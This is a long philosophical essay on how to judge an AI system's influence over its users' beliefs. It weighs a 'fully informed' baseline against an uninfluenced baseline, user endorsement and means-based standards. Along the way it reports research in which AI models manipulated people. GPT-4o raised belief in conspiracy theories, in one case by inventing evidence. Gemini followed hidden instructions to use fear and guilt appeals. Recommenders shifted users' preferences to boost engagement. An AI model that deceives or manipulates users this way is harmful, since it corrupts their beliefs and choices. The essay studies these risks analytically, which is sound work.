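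On Railton's account, facts about uranium and the laws of quantum mechanics make the probability one fifth, and an ideally informed person would judge it to be one fifth because of those facts. Her judgement doesn't make it so. In the same way, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because he is dehydrated, and the wants of Lonnie-Plus merely reflect this. The case of the two medicines fits this pattern well, because the evidence supports a credence of 0.95 that they interact dangerously and the informed user holds that credence for that reason. It is less clear what the informed person's view would reflect when the question is about value, and the philosopher David Enoch has challenged idealization on this point.

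Beliefs are also open to the conditional fallacy, as the parallel suggests. One example is the claim "I know all the relevant facts about these medicines." The informed user correctly believes this, so her b* for the claim is 1. The actual user has read one leaflet and ought to give the claim a credence near 0. Suppose she starts at 0.3, and an assistant could point out how much she hasn't read, say nothing, or congratulate her on her research.

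| What the assistant does | Her credence that she knows all the relevant facts | Distance from the informed user's credence (1) | Distance from the accurate credence (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out what she is missing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Says nothing | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Congratulates her | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A penalty for distance from b* would favour the congratulations. The same problem arises with the belief "I have nothing to learn from my pharmacist", which is true when the informed user holds it and false when the actual user does. An assistant that tried to give the actual user all the informed user's beliefs would therefore discourage her from asking anyone else, which a designer would not want from a penalty on influence.

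Chappell's first repair handles these claims by specifying what each one is about before the informed user judges it. "I know all the relevant facts" becomes "the woman who has read one leaflet knows all the relevant facts". The informed user gives this a credence of 0, and the actual user can safely adopt the same credence. A claim such as "these medicines interact" doesn't need rewording, because its truth doesn't depend on who believes it.

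Even so, copying the informed user's credence may not be enough. Suppose the actual user accepts from her assistant a credence of 0.95 that the combination is dangerous, without learning anything about the evidence behind it. She still expects 40% of patients' reports to describe no reaction if the combination is dangerous, and 80% if it is harmless. Each report of no reaction therefore halves her odds that it is dangerous. She starts at 19 to 1, so after five such reports her odds are about 0.6 to 1 and her credence is 0.37. The informed user has already taken these five reports into account, so reading them again leaves her at 0.95.

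An informed self who considered the user's actual situation would foresee this. She would want the user to have the 0.95 along with some idea of why it is so high, perhaps just that it already allows for the many patients who came to no harm. The standard then becomes Railton's, with beliefs in place of wants. The user should believe what her fully informed self would want her to believe in her actual situation. For most plain factual claims, this gives the same answer as b*.

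### What the advisor might want her to believe

To use the informed self's advice, we have to know what she is trying to achieve. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, illustrates this with John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John's wish reflects his own goals, not what is good for the neighbour. A fully informed self may also have different goals from the actual person, so her wishes for that person must meet some further standard. Requiring her to be benevolent is the natural solution, but it makes the theory circular, because benevolence means aiming at someone's well-being, which is the notion the theory is meant to define.

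A standard for beliefs can avoid this circularity if the advisor aims at accuracy, because we can define accuracy without mentioning her. If she aims at the user's good in general, the standard is circular again, and she may also want the user to hold false beliefs.

Simplification is the mildest case. Suppose the two medicines are dangerous together but safe if taken twelve hours apart. The evidence supports a credence of 0.95 that taking them together is dangerous and 0.05 that taking them apart is. The full explanation confuses the user, who ends up with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 instead. Her distances from b* add up to 1.10. If the assistant simply tells her never to combine them, she ends up at 0.95 for both, and her total distance is 0.90. The simple rule gets the smaller penalty even though it is partly false, and no advisor is needed to reach this result. A penalty on distance from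 b* already allows for the user's limits, because it depends on what she ends up believing.

The advisor makes a difference when the user could have understood the full explanation. Suppose the explanation would have left her at 0.9 and 0.1, a total distance of only 0.10. An advisor who cared about accuracy would want her to have it. One who cared about her safety might still prefer the simple rule, since she could forget the timing when she is tired. Doctors and parents make this choice all the time, often rightly. But it leaves someone with a less accurate belief for her own good, and an assistant that made it routinely for millions of people would have a great deal of power over what they believed.

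The advisor standard is harder to accept when it favors a comforting falsehood. Suppose the user has a serious illness, and the evidence gives her a 10% chance of living another five years. Her informed self might judge that she would spend her time more happily if she thought the chance was 60%. Under the advisor standard, the right credence for her is then 0.6. An assistant that truthfully convinces her the chance is 10% is penalized for leaving her credence 0.5 too low, while one that convinces her it is 60% incurs no penalty. A penalty adopted to discourage deception would therefore favor it in this case.

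Railton's own view of belief allows this outcome. He treated forming beliefs as one activity among others, so what it is rational for someone to believe depends partly on what she desires. He also remarked that reliable methods of inquiry have drawbacks and may get in the way of some people's ends. But he distinguished whether a belief is rational to hold from whether it is warranted, and he tied warrant to an external criterion such as the reliability of the process behind the belief. On this view, the patient's hope could be rational and still be unwarranted. A designer can use this distinction and ask the advisor only about warrant.

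Shemmer suggests a different restriction, meant to protect the actual person's autonomy. The advisor should give no advice that the actual person couldn't reasonably accept, even in principle. This seems to separate the two cases well. An assistant could say, "The details are easy to mix up, so never take both", and the user could keep following the rule. It could hardly say, "Believe 60%, because the real figure would upset you", and expect her to believe it.

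Shemmer's wording of the restriction is weaker than this, however. It requires only that somebody the person reasonably trusts could see the justification, because she may be unable to follow it herself. That is sensible for technical advice, but the patient's sister might also see the justification for the lie. To rule out the lie, a designer would need to require that the user herself could hear the reason and still keep the belief.

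Restricting the advisor to accuracy is simpler and probably the better choice for a penalty on influence. It has a drawback for the patient who would rather not know, because a level penalty at every turn would give the assistant a reason to tell her the figure whether she asks or not. Penalizing her ignorance only on questions she has raised would let the assistant stay silent, which would spare her the news without giving her a false belief.

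### An earlier use in AI

The idea of acting on what people would want if they knew more has been part of AI research for more than twenty years. Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the basis for the goals of an extremely powerful AI system. The system would look for what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and would act on these wishes only where different people's wishes converge.

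LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains the idea with an example in which a diamond is hidden in one of two boxes. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but you know it's in box B. Handing him box A would carry out his decision without helping him. You therefore imagine a version of Fred who knows where the diamond is, and conclude that he really wants box B.

In a comment beneath the post that crazy88 co-wrote, Yudkowsky described how a machine might do this. It would observe a person and build a model that predicts her decisions. It would then separate her values from her beliefs in the model, replace those beliefs with its own, and run the model again. If she is about to drink bleach that she thinks is water, the revised model predicts that she would choose water instead. Yudkowsky didn't think this would be easy, because an accurate model of human decisions would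 be very messy and might not divide neatly into values and beliefs.

In this procedure, "fully informed" effectively means "as informed as the machine". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, makes this explicit by asking what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew. A penalty on distance from b* would also have to substitute the machine's knowledge for full information, so any errors in the machine's beliefs would become errors in the standard.

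Yudkowsky's machine uses informed beliefs to work out what Fred wants and then hands him box B, so he gets his diamond whether or not he ever learns where it was. An assistant penalized for Fred's distance from b* would instead have a reason to tell him where the diamond is, and he could then choose for himself. This is more respectful in most cases, but it also means that the assistant acts directly on Fred's mind, so a mistake about b* could leave him with a false belief that he takes to other decisions.

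The post that crazy88 co-wrote also points out that philosophers and engineers need different things from an ideal advisor. A philosopher who defines a person's good by what her advisor would want needs an unambiguous and plausible answer in every case. Yudkowsky's proposal is a way to find out what people value, and it could be useful even if it were sometimes wrong. The influence penalty could also be useful despite some errors, though a designer would have to know roughly how often it was wrong and in which direction.

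### Why she should listen

Even if an ideal advisor gave clear answers, the person being advised might reasonably ignore them. Rosati argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that someone may not care about her advisor's wishes or the things her advisor cares about. On this argument, Loeb's first intuition counts against the theories he used it to explain.

In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor, a fully informed version of herself, has to empathize with her friends to understand fully how this makes them feel, and might then want her to be more tactful. But if the woman has no empathy, her advisor's wishes may leave her unmoved. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version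 of him would like him to. In Shemmer's account of the argument, the woman could say that the fully informed version isn't really her.

*The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997) defended full-information theories against two objections from Rosati. Rosati had objected that these theories identify a person with her current motives, although she may hold ideals that conflict with them. A tactless woman, for example, might wish she were kinder. Beaulieu replied that such ideals are among a person's motives, so an informed version of her would take them into account. Rosati had also worried that becoming informed might change a person's motives so much that her informed self would have no authority over her. Beaulieu argued that the changes would be beneficial.

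His point about ideals is good, but it applies only to people who have the relevant ideals. If the woman has never wished to be kinder, we need another reason why the advisor's view should count for her. The argument that the changes are beneficial also requires a measure of benefit. We can't use what the informed self wants without assuming the authority that Rosati questioned. If we use what the actual woman wants instead, we need a reason to think that she would welcome the change.

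*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) presents a recent version of the objection. David is miserable in a foreign country and considers turning on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang argues that if David's informed self has become a fan of music and wants him to go, this gives the actual David no reason to go, since he may feel nothing for music now. If David already loves music, he has a reason, but it depends on his present state of mind, and Railton wanted a person's good to be independent of that. The example seems less damaging if David would start to enjoy himself once he got there. People often discover that they like things by trying them, and they are usually glad that somebody persuaded them.

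Norlin proposed a more modest solution, limiting the advisor to what the person herself is capable of knowing. He thought Rosati might accept this, because her objections apply to advisors who know everything about a person's options. The limit is fairly easy to adopt for beliefs, since a designer who asks what a stated body of evidence supports doesn't need an advisor with new tastes or a new personality.

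The objection is also weaker for ordinary factual beliefs than for wants. According to Shemmer, Rosati allowed that the informed point of view can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made us seek it. The woman with the two medicines asks about them because she doesn't want to poison herself. Her informed self knows whether they are dangerous. Since the actual woman has good reason to care about that, she can't easily dismiss the 0.95 as the opinion of someone with different tastes.

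The case is different if she is asking whether to leave her church. To appreciate the alternative vividly, her advisor would have to know what it is like to live for years without faith, and might lose her own faith by finding out. Rosati and another critic, David Sobel, doubt that one person could fully appreciate both lives. The advisor might then sincerely want the actual woman to believe that prayer is a waste of time. The actual woman could accept every historical fact her advisor told her about the church and still see no reason to take this advice.

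## Two rival standards for judging influence

The woman who wonders whether to leave her church might reasonably distrust any standard based on what a better-informed person would believe. Two rival standards don't rely on this. One uses the uninfluenced baseline, and the other judges influence by whether she approves of it or by the means the assistant used.

### What she would have believed anyway

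The uninfluenced baseline appeals to people who don't want to decide what others should think. Carroll and colleagues, who applied it to preferences, named a few changes they trusted, which they called "safe shifts", without claiming to know which changes in a person are good. They reasoned that a system that kept its users close to these shifts would probably do little damage. They treated a large departure as a reason to investigate the system, and accepted that some flagged systems would turn out to be harmless. A designer who uses this method never has to rule on religion or politics, or trust an AI system to do so.

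They tried it on simulated users of a recommender system. The simulation represents each user's preferences and each item as a list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the user's engagement with the item. At each step the recommender shows her a selection of items, she chooses from it, and the selection affects her preferences at the next step.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on records of what users had seen and chosen. The network estimates a user's preferences, and an assumed rule turns the estimate into a prediction of her next choice. Training improves the estimates by comparing these predictions with her actual choices. A designer can then use the network to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before deploying it.

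Carroll and colleagues used two safe shifts. In one, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop "naturally", as they would if the recommender picked items at random. The distance from either is

D = engagement with actual preferences − engagement with safe preferences

summed over the items she chose. Suppose a recommender turns a lover of documentaries into a fan of quiz shows and then serves her quiz shows. Her engagement is high, but the person she would otherwise have been would find the same items dull, so D is large.

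Let r be her engagement with her actual preferences, r0 with her initial ones and rn with her natural ones. If the designer subtracts each distance with a weight of one third, the objective becomes

r − (r − r0)/3 − (r − rn)/3 = (r + r0 + rn)/3

With the equal weighting that the experiment used, the recommender does best by choosing items that would please all three versions of the user.

The researchers made some preferences easier to satisfy than others by having users who held them choose less randomly. This gave a recommender that planned ahead an incentive to move users towards those preferences. The table shows average totals over 1,000 simulated runs. The sums differ slightly from the other columns because of rounding.

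| Recommender | Engagement with actual preferences | With initial preferences | With natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% for the recommender that planned ahead. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree. With the penalty, the recommender chose items that suited users' initial and natural preferences much better. The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalized system learned to maximize that same sum.

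These recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves, and the researchers could look up those users' true preferences, which no company can do with its customers. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained more recommenders on the network's imitation of the users, and the penalized one again did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36. When they also used the network to estimate the scores, the estimates ranked the two systems correctly but gave the unpenalized one 7.17, more than twice its true score. Such estimates may rank systems correctly and still make a harmful one look safer than it is.

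The random recommender isn't entirely neutral either, because it still has to show users something, and what it shows affects them. Its users' preferences also drifted, in the opposite direction to the drift the unpenalized recommenders caused.

### Correction as influence

An ordinary experiment can estimate the uninfluenced baseline for beliefs. Researchers randomly assign some people to discuss one of their beliefs with an assistant and others to discuss something else. The second group's beliefs show roughly what the first group would have believed without the discussion. This is an advantage over the informed baseline, since nobody can recruit a control group of fully informed people.

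The problem arises when the assistant corrects a false belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to talk people out of conspiracy theories had failed because the counterevidence was too weak and general. In their experiments, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then either argued against that evidence over three rounds or discussed an unrelated topic.

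The researchers corrected their data in September 2026. The updated archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, covers 2,044 conspiracy believers and shows that talking with an AI reduced belief by about 20%. The reduction was still present two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

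Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment and tested several variations of it. In the second of their two experiments, believers fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 0-to-100 belief scale after discussing their theory with GPT-5.2. Those who instead talked about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system fell by 1.4 points. Among people who started above the midpoint, 23.1% of those who discussed their theory ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the others.

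The uninfluenced baseline, estimated from the people who talked about other things, is about 79. Measured from there, the AI incurs a penalty of about 0.13 for moving the average believer to 65.9, even though it did so with evidence. The baseline includes whatever the believer would have learned elsewhere, so an assistant that only speeds up a correction incurs no lasting penalty. That defends the baseline in the case of the user whose pharmacist would have warned her tomorrow, but not here, because hardly anyone in the control group changed their mind and the effect in the 2024 experiments outlasted the conversation by months.

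The uninfluenced baseline also fails to separate correcting people from misleading them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which an AI was instructed to argue for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. A standard version of GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.9 points when arguing against the theory and raised it by 11.9 points when arguing for it. Beliefs had barely changed in earlier control groups, so each person's starting belief is a reasonable uninfluenced baseline. For the average participant, the penalty for distance from that baseline is then 0.129 for the debunking and 0.119 for the promotion. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a penalty for distance from informed beliefs would nearly always have favoured the debunking.

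The evidence for these effects is fairly strong, but it comes largely from one circle of researchers. Several of them also worked with Rabb, Levontin and colleagues on *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, which extends the method to some much older theories.

The uninfluenced baseline looks better when the facts are still emerging. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes similar dialogues about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the assassination of Charlie Kirk. The dialogues increased trust in the official explanation of Kirk's killing. In the first days after such an event, the official explanation may change, and nobody can say with much confidence what a fully informed person would believe. If an assistant were moving millions of people towards one account then, its developer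 ought to know, even if the account later proved correct. The uninfluenced baseline would detect this. It probably works better as an alarm, close to how Carroll and colleagues meant it, than as a penalty that an assistant learns to minimize.

### What the user approves of

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, reject the uninfluenced baseline for a different reason. They agree with Carroll and colleagues that a recommender should be penalized for the wrong kind of change to users' preferences. But some people are glad that a recommender changed their tastes, and a comparison with random recommendations can't identify these people.

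Ashton and Franklin argue that only meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, for example. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. A recommender that gradually brought this about would help the author, even though it would move the author away from the uninfluenced baseline.

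People also care how they change. Many would happily acquire a taste by trying new things but would object to a company instilling it in them. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a system able to predict its effect on someone should ask her first, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they are about to see.

The endorsement standard extends easily to beliefs. A nervous traveller may ask an assistant to talk her out of thinking that her plane will crash, while another user may ask it to leave her faith alone. Under this standard the assistant can honour both requests, because its influence is judged by what each user says she wants rather than by someone else's idea of an informed person.

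People differ in how far they want evidence to change their minds. About 12 days after one of the 2024 experiments, participants rated statements such as one that puts a person's beliefs above any evidence against them. *Just the Facts* includes a new analysis of their answers, which found that the dialogues had more effect on people who rejected such statements more strongly, by about 3.7 points for each standard deviation. But the dialogues still moved people whose rejection was one standard deviation weaker than average by 12.2 points. Some of these people might have refused the correction if the researchers had asked them in advance, and under the endorsement standard the AI should then have left them alone. A supporter of that standard can accept this because adults are entitled to ignore evidence, at least when only they bear the consequences.

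A harder case for the standard is a user whose approval came from the influence itself. In the conspiracy experiment with standard GPT-4o, participants rated the AI as more informative and less adversarial, and its arguments more highly, when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. In an earlier experiment, with the model's safeguards removed, the average rating for new information was 6.15 out of 10 after promotion and 5.14 after debunking. Overall ratings went in the opposite direction in one of the paper's pooled analyses, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. Still, the ratings in these two experiments would have rewarded the AI for misleading people.

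One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. The researchers didn't ask whether the participant approved of the first conversation, but the answer would probably have been yes at 99% and no at 10%. To prefer the later answer, we need a reason to think the participant was better placed to judge by then, and the obvious one is that they were better informed.

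Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could deliberately change a user's meta-preferences and then change her preferences with her full approval. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, which would make this harder, but they don't say how much harder.

An assistant that needs only advance approval for each change can still lead a user away from what the evidence supports. Suppose the user with the two medicines correctly gives credence 0.95 to the danger, finds the worry unpleasant, and will approve any change of up to 0.1 from whatever she believes at the time. The assistant can then take her from 0.95 to 0.05 in nine steps, with her permission at every one, even though she would have refused the whole change at the outset. The designer can prevent this by holding the assistant to what she approved before the first step, but that approval was probably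 conditional, since she wanted to hear that the medicines were safe if they were safe. Checking that condition requires knowing what the evidence supports, so the designer needs b* again.

The same is true of the nervous traveller, who presumably doesn't want reassurance about a plane with a failing engine. Asking for her approval after she knows how things turned out helps, and some researchers train models on such hindsight feedback, but this also relies on her being better informed later. Relying on her approval alone is also risky, because training a model on user approval rewards any method that wins it.

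Not every request depends on the truth in this way. A patient who would rather not know her chances of survival wants silence whether the news is good or bad. Judging influence by her endorsement seems right in this case, and a penalty on distance from informed beliefs can also respect her wishes if it applies to her ignorance only on questions she has raised. The assistant then needs her approval to discuss a topic, but the accuracy of its answers is judged against the evidence.

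### How the influence works on her

Means-based standards judge influence by how it is exerted, not by whether the user approves of it or what she ends up believing. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) collects objections that philosophers and others have raised to influence. It presumes that influence is acceptable unless something makes it wrong. The influence may be secret, for instance, in that the person doesn't know that someone is trying to influence her, or how. It may happen without her consent or be too hard to resist. It may also bypass her reason, for example by repeating a claim until it feels true, burying relevant information under irrelevant information, or frightening her.

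*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) illustrates the idea with two AI models. One gives a person facts that help her make a well-informed decision about her health, while the other uses fear to pressure her into a bad one. On a means-based view, what matters is that the facts leave her free to weigh and reject them. If she rejects them and is wrong, the mistake is at least her own. This view is also easier to apply, because a developer can inspect a model's outputs before release but not yet the beliefs its users will form.

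King was introducing a large Google DeepMind study of such methods, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which included nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The study defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. It also distinguishes the harm in the process, which occurs even if the attempt fails, from any harm in the outcome.

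Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Most then talked for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to move their opinion in a particular direction. One version of the model was also instructed to use manipulative techniques. The other had the same kind of hidden goal without that instruction, and was not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The remaining third of participants read a set of cards that also favoured one side. Everyone then gave a final opinion and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

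A second language model searched the public policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the replies from the version with manipulative instructions and 8.8% of those from the other version. The effects on people differed much less:

| Topic | What happened to people's opinions |
|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions had more effect than the cards, with no significant difference between the two |
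| Investments | Both versions had more effect than the cards. Manipulative instructions led more people to strengthen a view they already leaned towards, but did not lead significantly more to reverse one |
| Food supplements | Manipulative instructions led more people to reverse a preference than either the cards or the other version did. Without those instructions, the model strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards did |

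Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model made such appeals, and more likely to where it disparaged other people or cast doubt on their surroundings. But these are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when somebody was already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure manipulative techniques and their effects separately. This doesn't count against the means-based view, since an attempt to manipulate someone can wrong her even if it fails. But it suggests that penalizing manipulative techniques would do fairly little to protect people's beliefs. The study also doesn't show whose beliefs improved, because the funds and supplements were invented and the researchers recorded whether people moved in the model's direction, not whether they moved towards what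 the evidence supported. The cards are a poor baseline for uninfluenced belief, because they were also an attempt to persuade.

King's example changes both the means and the outcome, so the verdict is the same under every standard. The verdicts differ when means that look good produce a false belief, or when bad means produce an accurate one.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues show how means that look respectable can produce false beliefs. When they instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points on average, though only 5.9% of its checked claims were clearly false. It could do this by emphasizing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. An evaluator using a means-based standard can object that the AI withheld relevant information, but every answer leaves out most of what could be said. To decide which omissions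 matter, the evaluator has to ask how the missing facts would have changed the user's beliefs, which is very close to asking how far she is from b*.

The opposite case is a bigger problem for the informed baseline. The stubborn user's credence rose only to 0.6 after a fair summary of the studies, but to 0.93 after the assistant told her every evening about one patient's death. If b* is 0.95, the repeated story leaves her much closer to it. A defender of b* can reply that the story also affected her other beliefs. For example, the evidence might support a credence of 0.02 that she would die if she took both medicines, while the summary leaves her at 0.05 and the story leaves her at 0.5. The two distances then add up to 0.38 for the summary and 0.50 for the story, so the summary incurs the smaller penalty.

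This reply works only if the designer thought to include her belief about dying, and it doesn't work against methods that produce no false belief. If the assistant nagged her until she gave in, she might end up at 0.93 on the danger and 0.02 on dying, very close to b* on both. The informed baseline gives no reason to object to this, but most people would object. A designer who uses the baseline should also restrict the means the assistant can use to influence her.

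Such a restriction might do little to weaken an AI's ability to correct people. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, the standard dialogues reduced belief by 10.9 points. The reduction was 9.1 points when participants were told that the AI would try to change their minds, and 11.6 when the AI was instructed to inform people instead of persuading them. The only change that clearly weakened the effect, to 3.8 points, was instructing the AI to argue without facts or reasoning. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so honesty about the AI's purpose may weaken the effect somewhat. But an assistant that relies on evidence seems able to correct people about as well when it admits what it is doing as when it doesn't.

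### Between the means and the belief

The philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation falls between these views. Noggle held that there are ideals for what people believe, want and feel. For example, a belief should fit the evidence, and fear should be in proportion to the danger. On his account, to manipulate someone is to try to lead her away from such ideals.

Like a means-based standard, this test concerns what one party does to another, so an assistant that leaves a user ignorant hasn't necessarily manipulated her. But like the informed baseline, the test also requires an account of how she ought to think, and its result depends on which direction the influence moves her. The clipped penalty is similar in both respects.

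Noggle's ideals cover more than credences, which helps with some of the cases above. Photographs of internal bleeding would be manipulative if the assistant used them to make the user more afraid than the danger warrants, but not if it used them to correct her complacency. Repeating the story about one patient would be manipulative even though it brings her credence closer to 0.95, because it leads her to base a belief about thousands of patients on a single case. The distance between two credences does not capture this fault.

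On Noggle's account, however, the relevant ideals are those the influencer accepts for the other person, so someone who sincerely passes on a mistake is not manipulating anybody. That seems right as an account of blame, but it does little to protect the user. If an assistant wrongly believes the two medicines are safe together and tells her so, it hasn't manipulated her, but she is still in danger. A penalty on distance from b* would catch the error only if somebody else estimated b*, because the assistant's own estimate would contain the same mistake.

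## Would full information fix one set of beliefs?

A penalty on distance from b* assumes that there is a single b*. Suppose two equally well-informed versions of the same woman would give a claim credences of 0.3 and 0.9, and an assistant moves her from 0.5 to 0.9. The assistant has either brought her exactly to her informed belief or left her three times as far from it as before, depending on which version we use. Critics of full-information theories have argued since the 1990s that informed versions of a person would disagree about what to want, or that no such version could exist. Most of these arguments fail for ordinary factual beliefs, but such beliefs raise a separate problem, because the effect of evidence depends on what a person already believed.

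### Knowing many lives at first hand

An ideal advisor to the woman who is thinking of leaving her church would have to compare her life if she stays with the lives she might lead if she leaves. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that such a comparison is unworkable because nobody could come to know all those lives in the way it requires.

If some things can be known only by experience, the advisor has to live each life herself rather than learn about it from descriptions. Even a long description of thirty years of prayer may leave out what those years feel like, much as a description of a fruit leaves out its taste.

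The advisor might live the lives one after another and remember each, but then the earlier lives would spoil the later ones. Sobel's example, which he repeated in a note to *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), is the first kiss. A person has many possible first kisses, and an advisor who remembers several can't experience the next one as someone who had never kissed anyone would. Campbell (2006) makes the same point with the assassination of John F. Kennedy in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, a master's thesis that defends a kind of ideal advisor. If every life includes 1963, the news has its proper effect on the advisor only the first time.

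She might instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Each life would then feel as it should, but she would still have to compare them. At the end of the devout life she might judge it the best she could have had, and at the end of a secular one she might think the devout life a waste. Having lived both lives gives her no reason to favour either judgement, because each life comes with its own view of the other. Campbell calls this the problem of too many voices and says he knows of no adequate solution when no further fact makes one judgement correct.

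In a passage that Murphy quotes, Sobel objected that the limitations which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, a first kiss matters partly because the person hasn't already had a hundred.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argued that an advisor who appreciated every life would have no standpoint from which to choose between them. Norlin's 1995 review explains the argument by contrasting the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream flavor. Someone who chooses licorice over peach keeps the tastes she had before, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Most people could fully appreciate only one of these lives, because appreciating each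 takes a certain kind of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left to prefer one to the other.

Norlin objects that Rosati never proves such an advisor impossible and shows only that imagining one raises vexing problems. That seems fair. Novelists imagine the lives of a few characters and keep their own preferences, though the advisor would have to imagine every life a person might lead.

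Campbell tried to rescue the version with amnesia by asking the advisor which life is more satisfying, an easier question than which life she would want. She lives each life as often as she needs to and compares the lives two at a time, giving two points to the more satisfying one, or one point to each if she can't tell. Campbell argues that anyone who had exactly the same experiences would produce roughly the same ranking, because how satisfying an experience feels is a fact about that experience. But he allows that the most satisfying life open to a person might be that of a serial killer, and hopes that most people would still not want it for themselves. His judges agree because there is a fact for them to get right, which is promising for beliefs but doesn't help much with wants.

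Sobel, who both defends and criticizes theories of this family, later became less sure of his own objection. In a 2016 postscript, he suggested that nobody may need to fit all the lives into one mind. It might be enough to compare futures in pairs, or each life could be scored separately, for example by the percentage of the person's preferences that it satisfies. Bramble doubts both suggestions in a review of *From Valuing to Value*, the book containing the postscript. He doesn't see how anyone could build a reasonably detailed ranking from comparisons between pairs. He also asks how a person's preferences about her own life could be informed enough to have authority if she knows little about the other lives she might have led.

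### More than one informed self

Information can narrow a person's options by removing wants that rest on mistakes, such as the wish to drink a glass of petrol she thinks is gin. But it also adds wants, as Horne (2022) points out in *Too many cooks*. A person who has never heard of kiwi fruit doesn't want one, but she might love it if she tried it, and the same goes for careers, places and people.

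Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants health, friendship and intellectual stimulation, and wants very strongly to protect the environment. She might do equally well as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investment banker in green technology. If only her own desires count, she might also do well as an eco-terrorist, with close friends, absorbing work and a powerful sense of purpose. If one informed self can appreciate all these lives and finds them equally attractive, Greenie has equally good reason to live any of them. If no single self can appreciate them all, she has several informed selves, and the conservationist and the eco-terrorist are disgusted by each other, even though both developed from the same Greenie.

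Horne would let the actual Greenie decide which informed self to listen to. That may be a sensible way to live, but it can't provide the baseline for a penalty on influence, because an assistant that could affect her choice could lower its own penalty by doing so.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that a person would recognize her informed self. No human brain could hold anything close to full information, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light that bounce between tiny mirrors. He can't explain the appeal to the actual Carlsmith, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, and he thinks it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but this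 proves very little, because he might also come to agree with the results of brainwashing if he went through that.

There could also be many galaxy Joes. Carlsmith suggests that the order in which someone learns things might change where he ends up, even if he learns everything eventually, just as meeting one person can lead someone to a new city, new books and new politics. He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may regard the novel as brainwashing before she reads it, but would regard it as an insight afterward. Requiring her to be fully informed doesn't settle which view is correct, how long she should reflect, or how she should weigh her intuitions against her principles, and different procedures for reflection may lead to different values.

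Carlsmith makes an exception where there is an independent standard of truth. If a fiery speaker convinces a listener that two plus two is five, the speaker has led the listener astray, whatever the listener thinks of the speech afterwards.

### What carries over to beliefs

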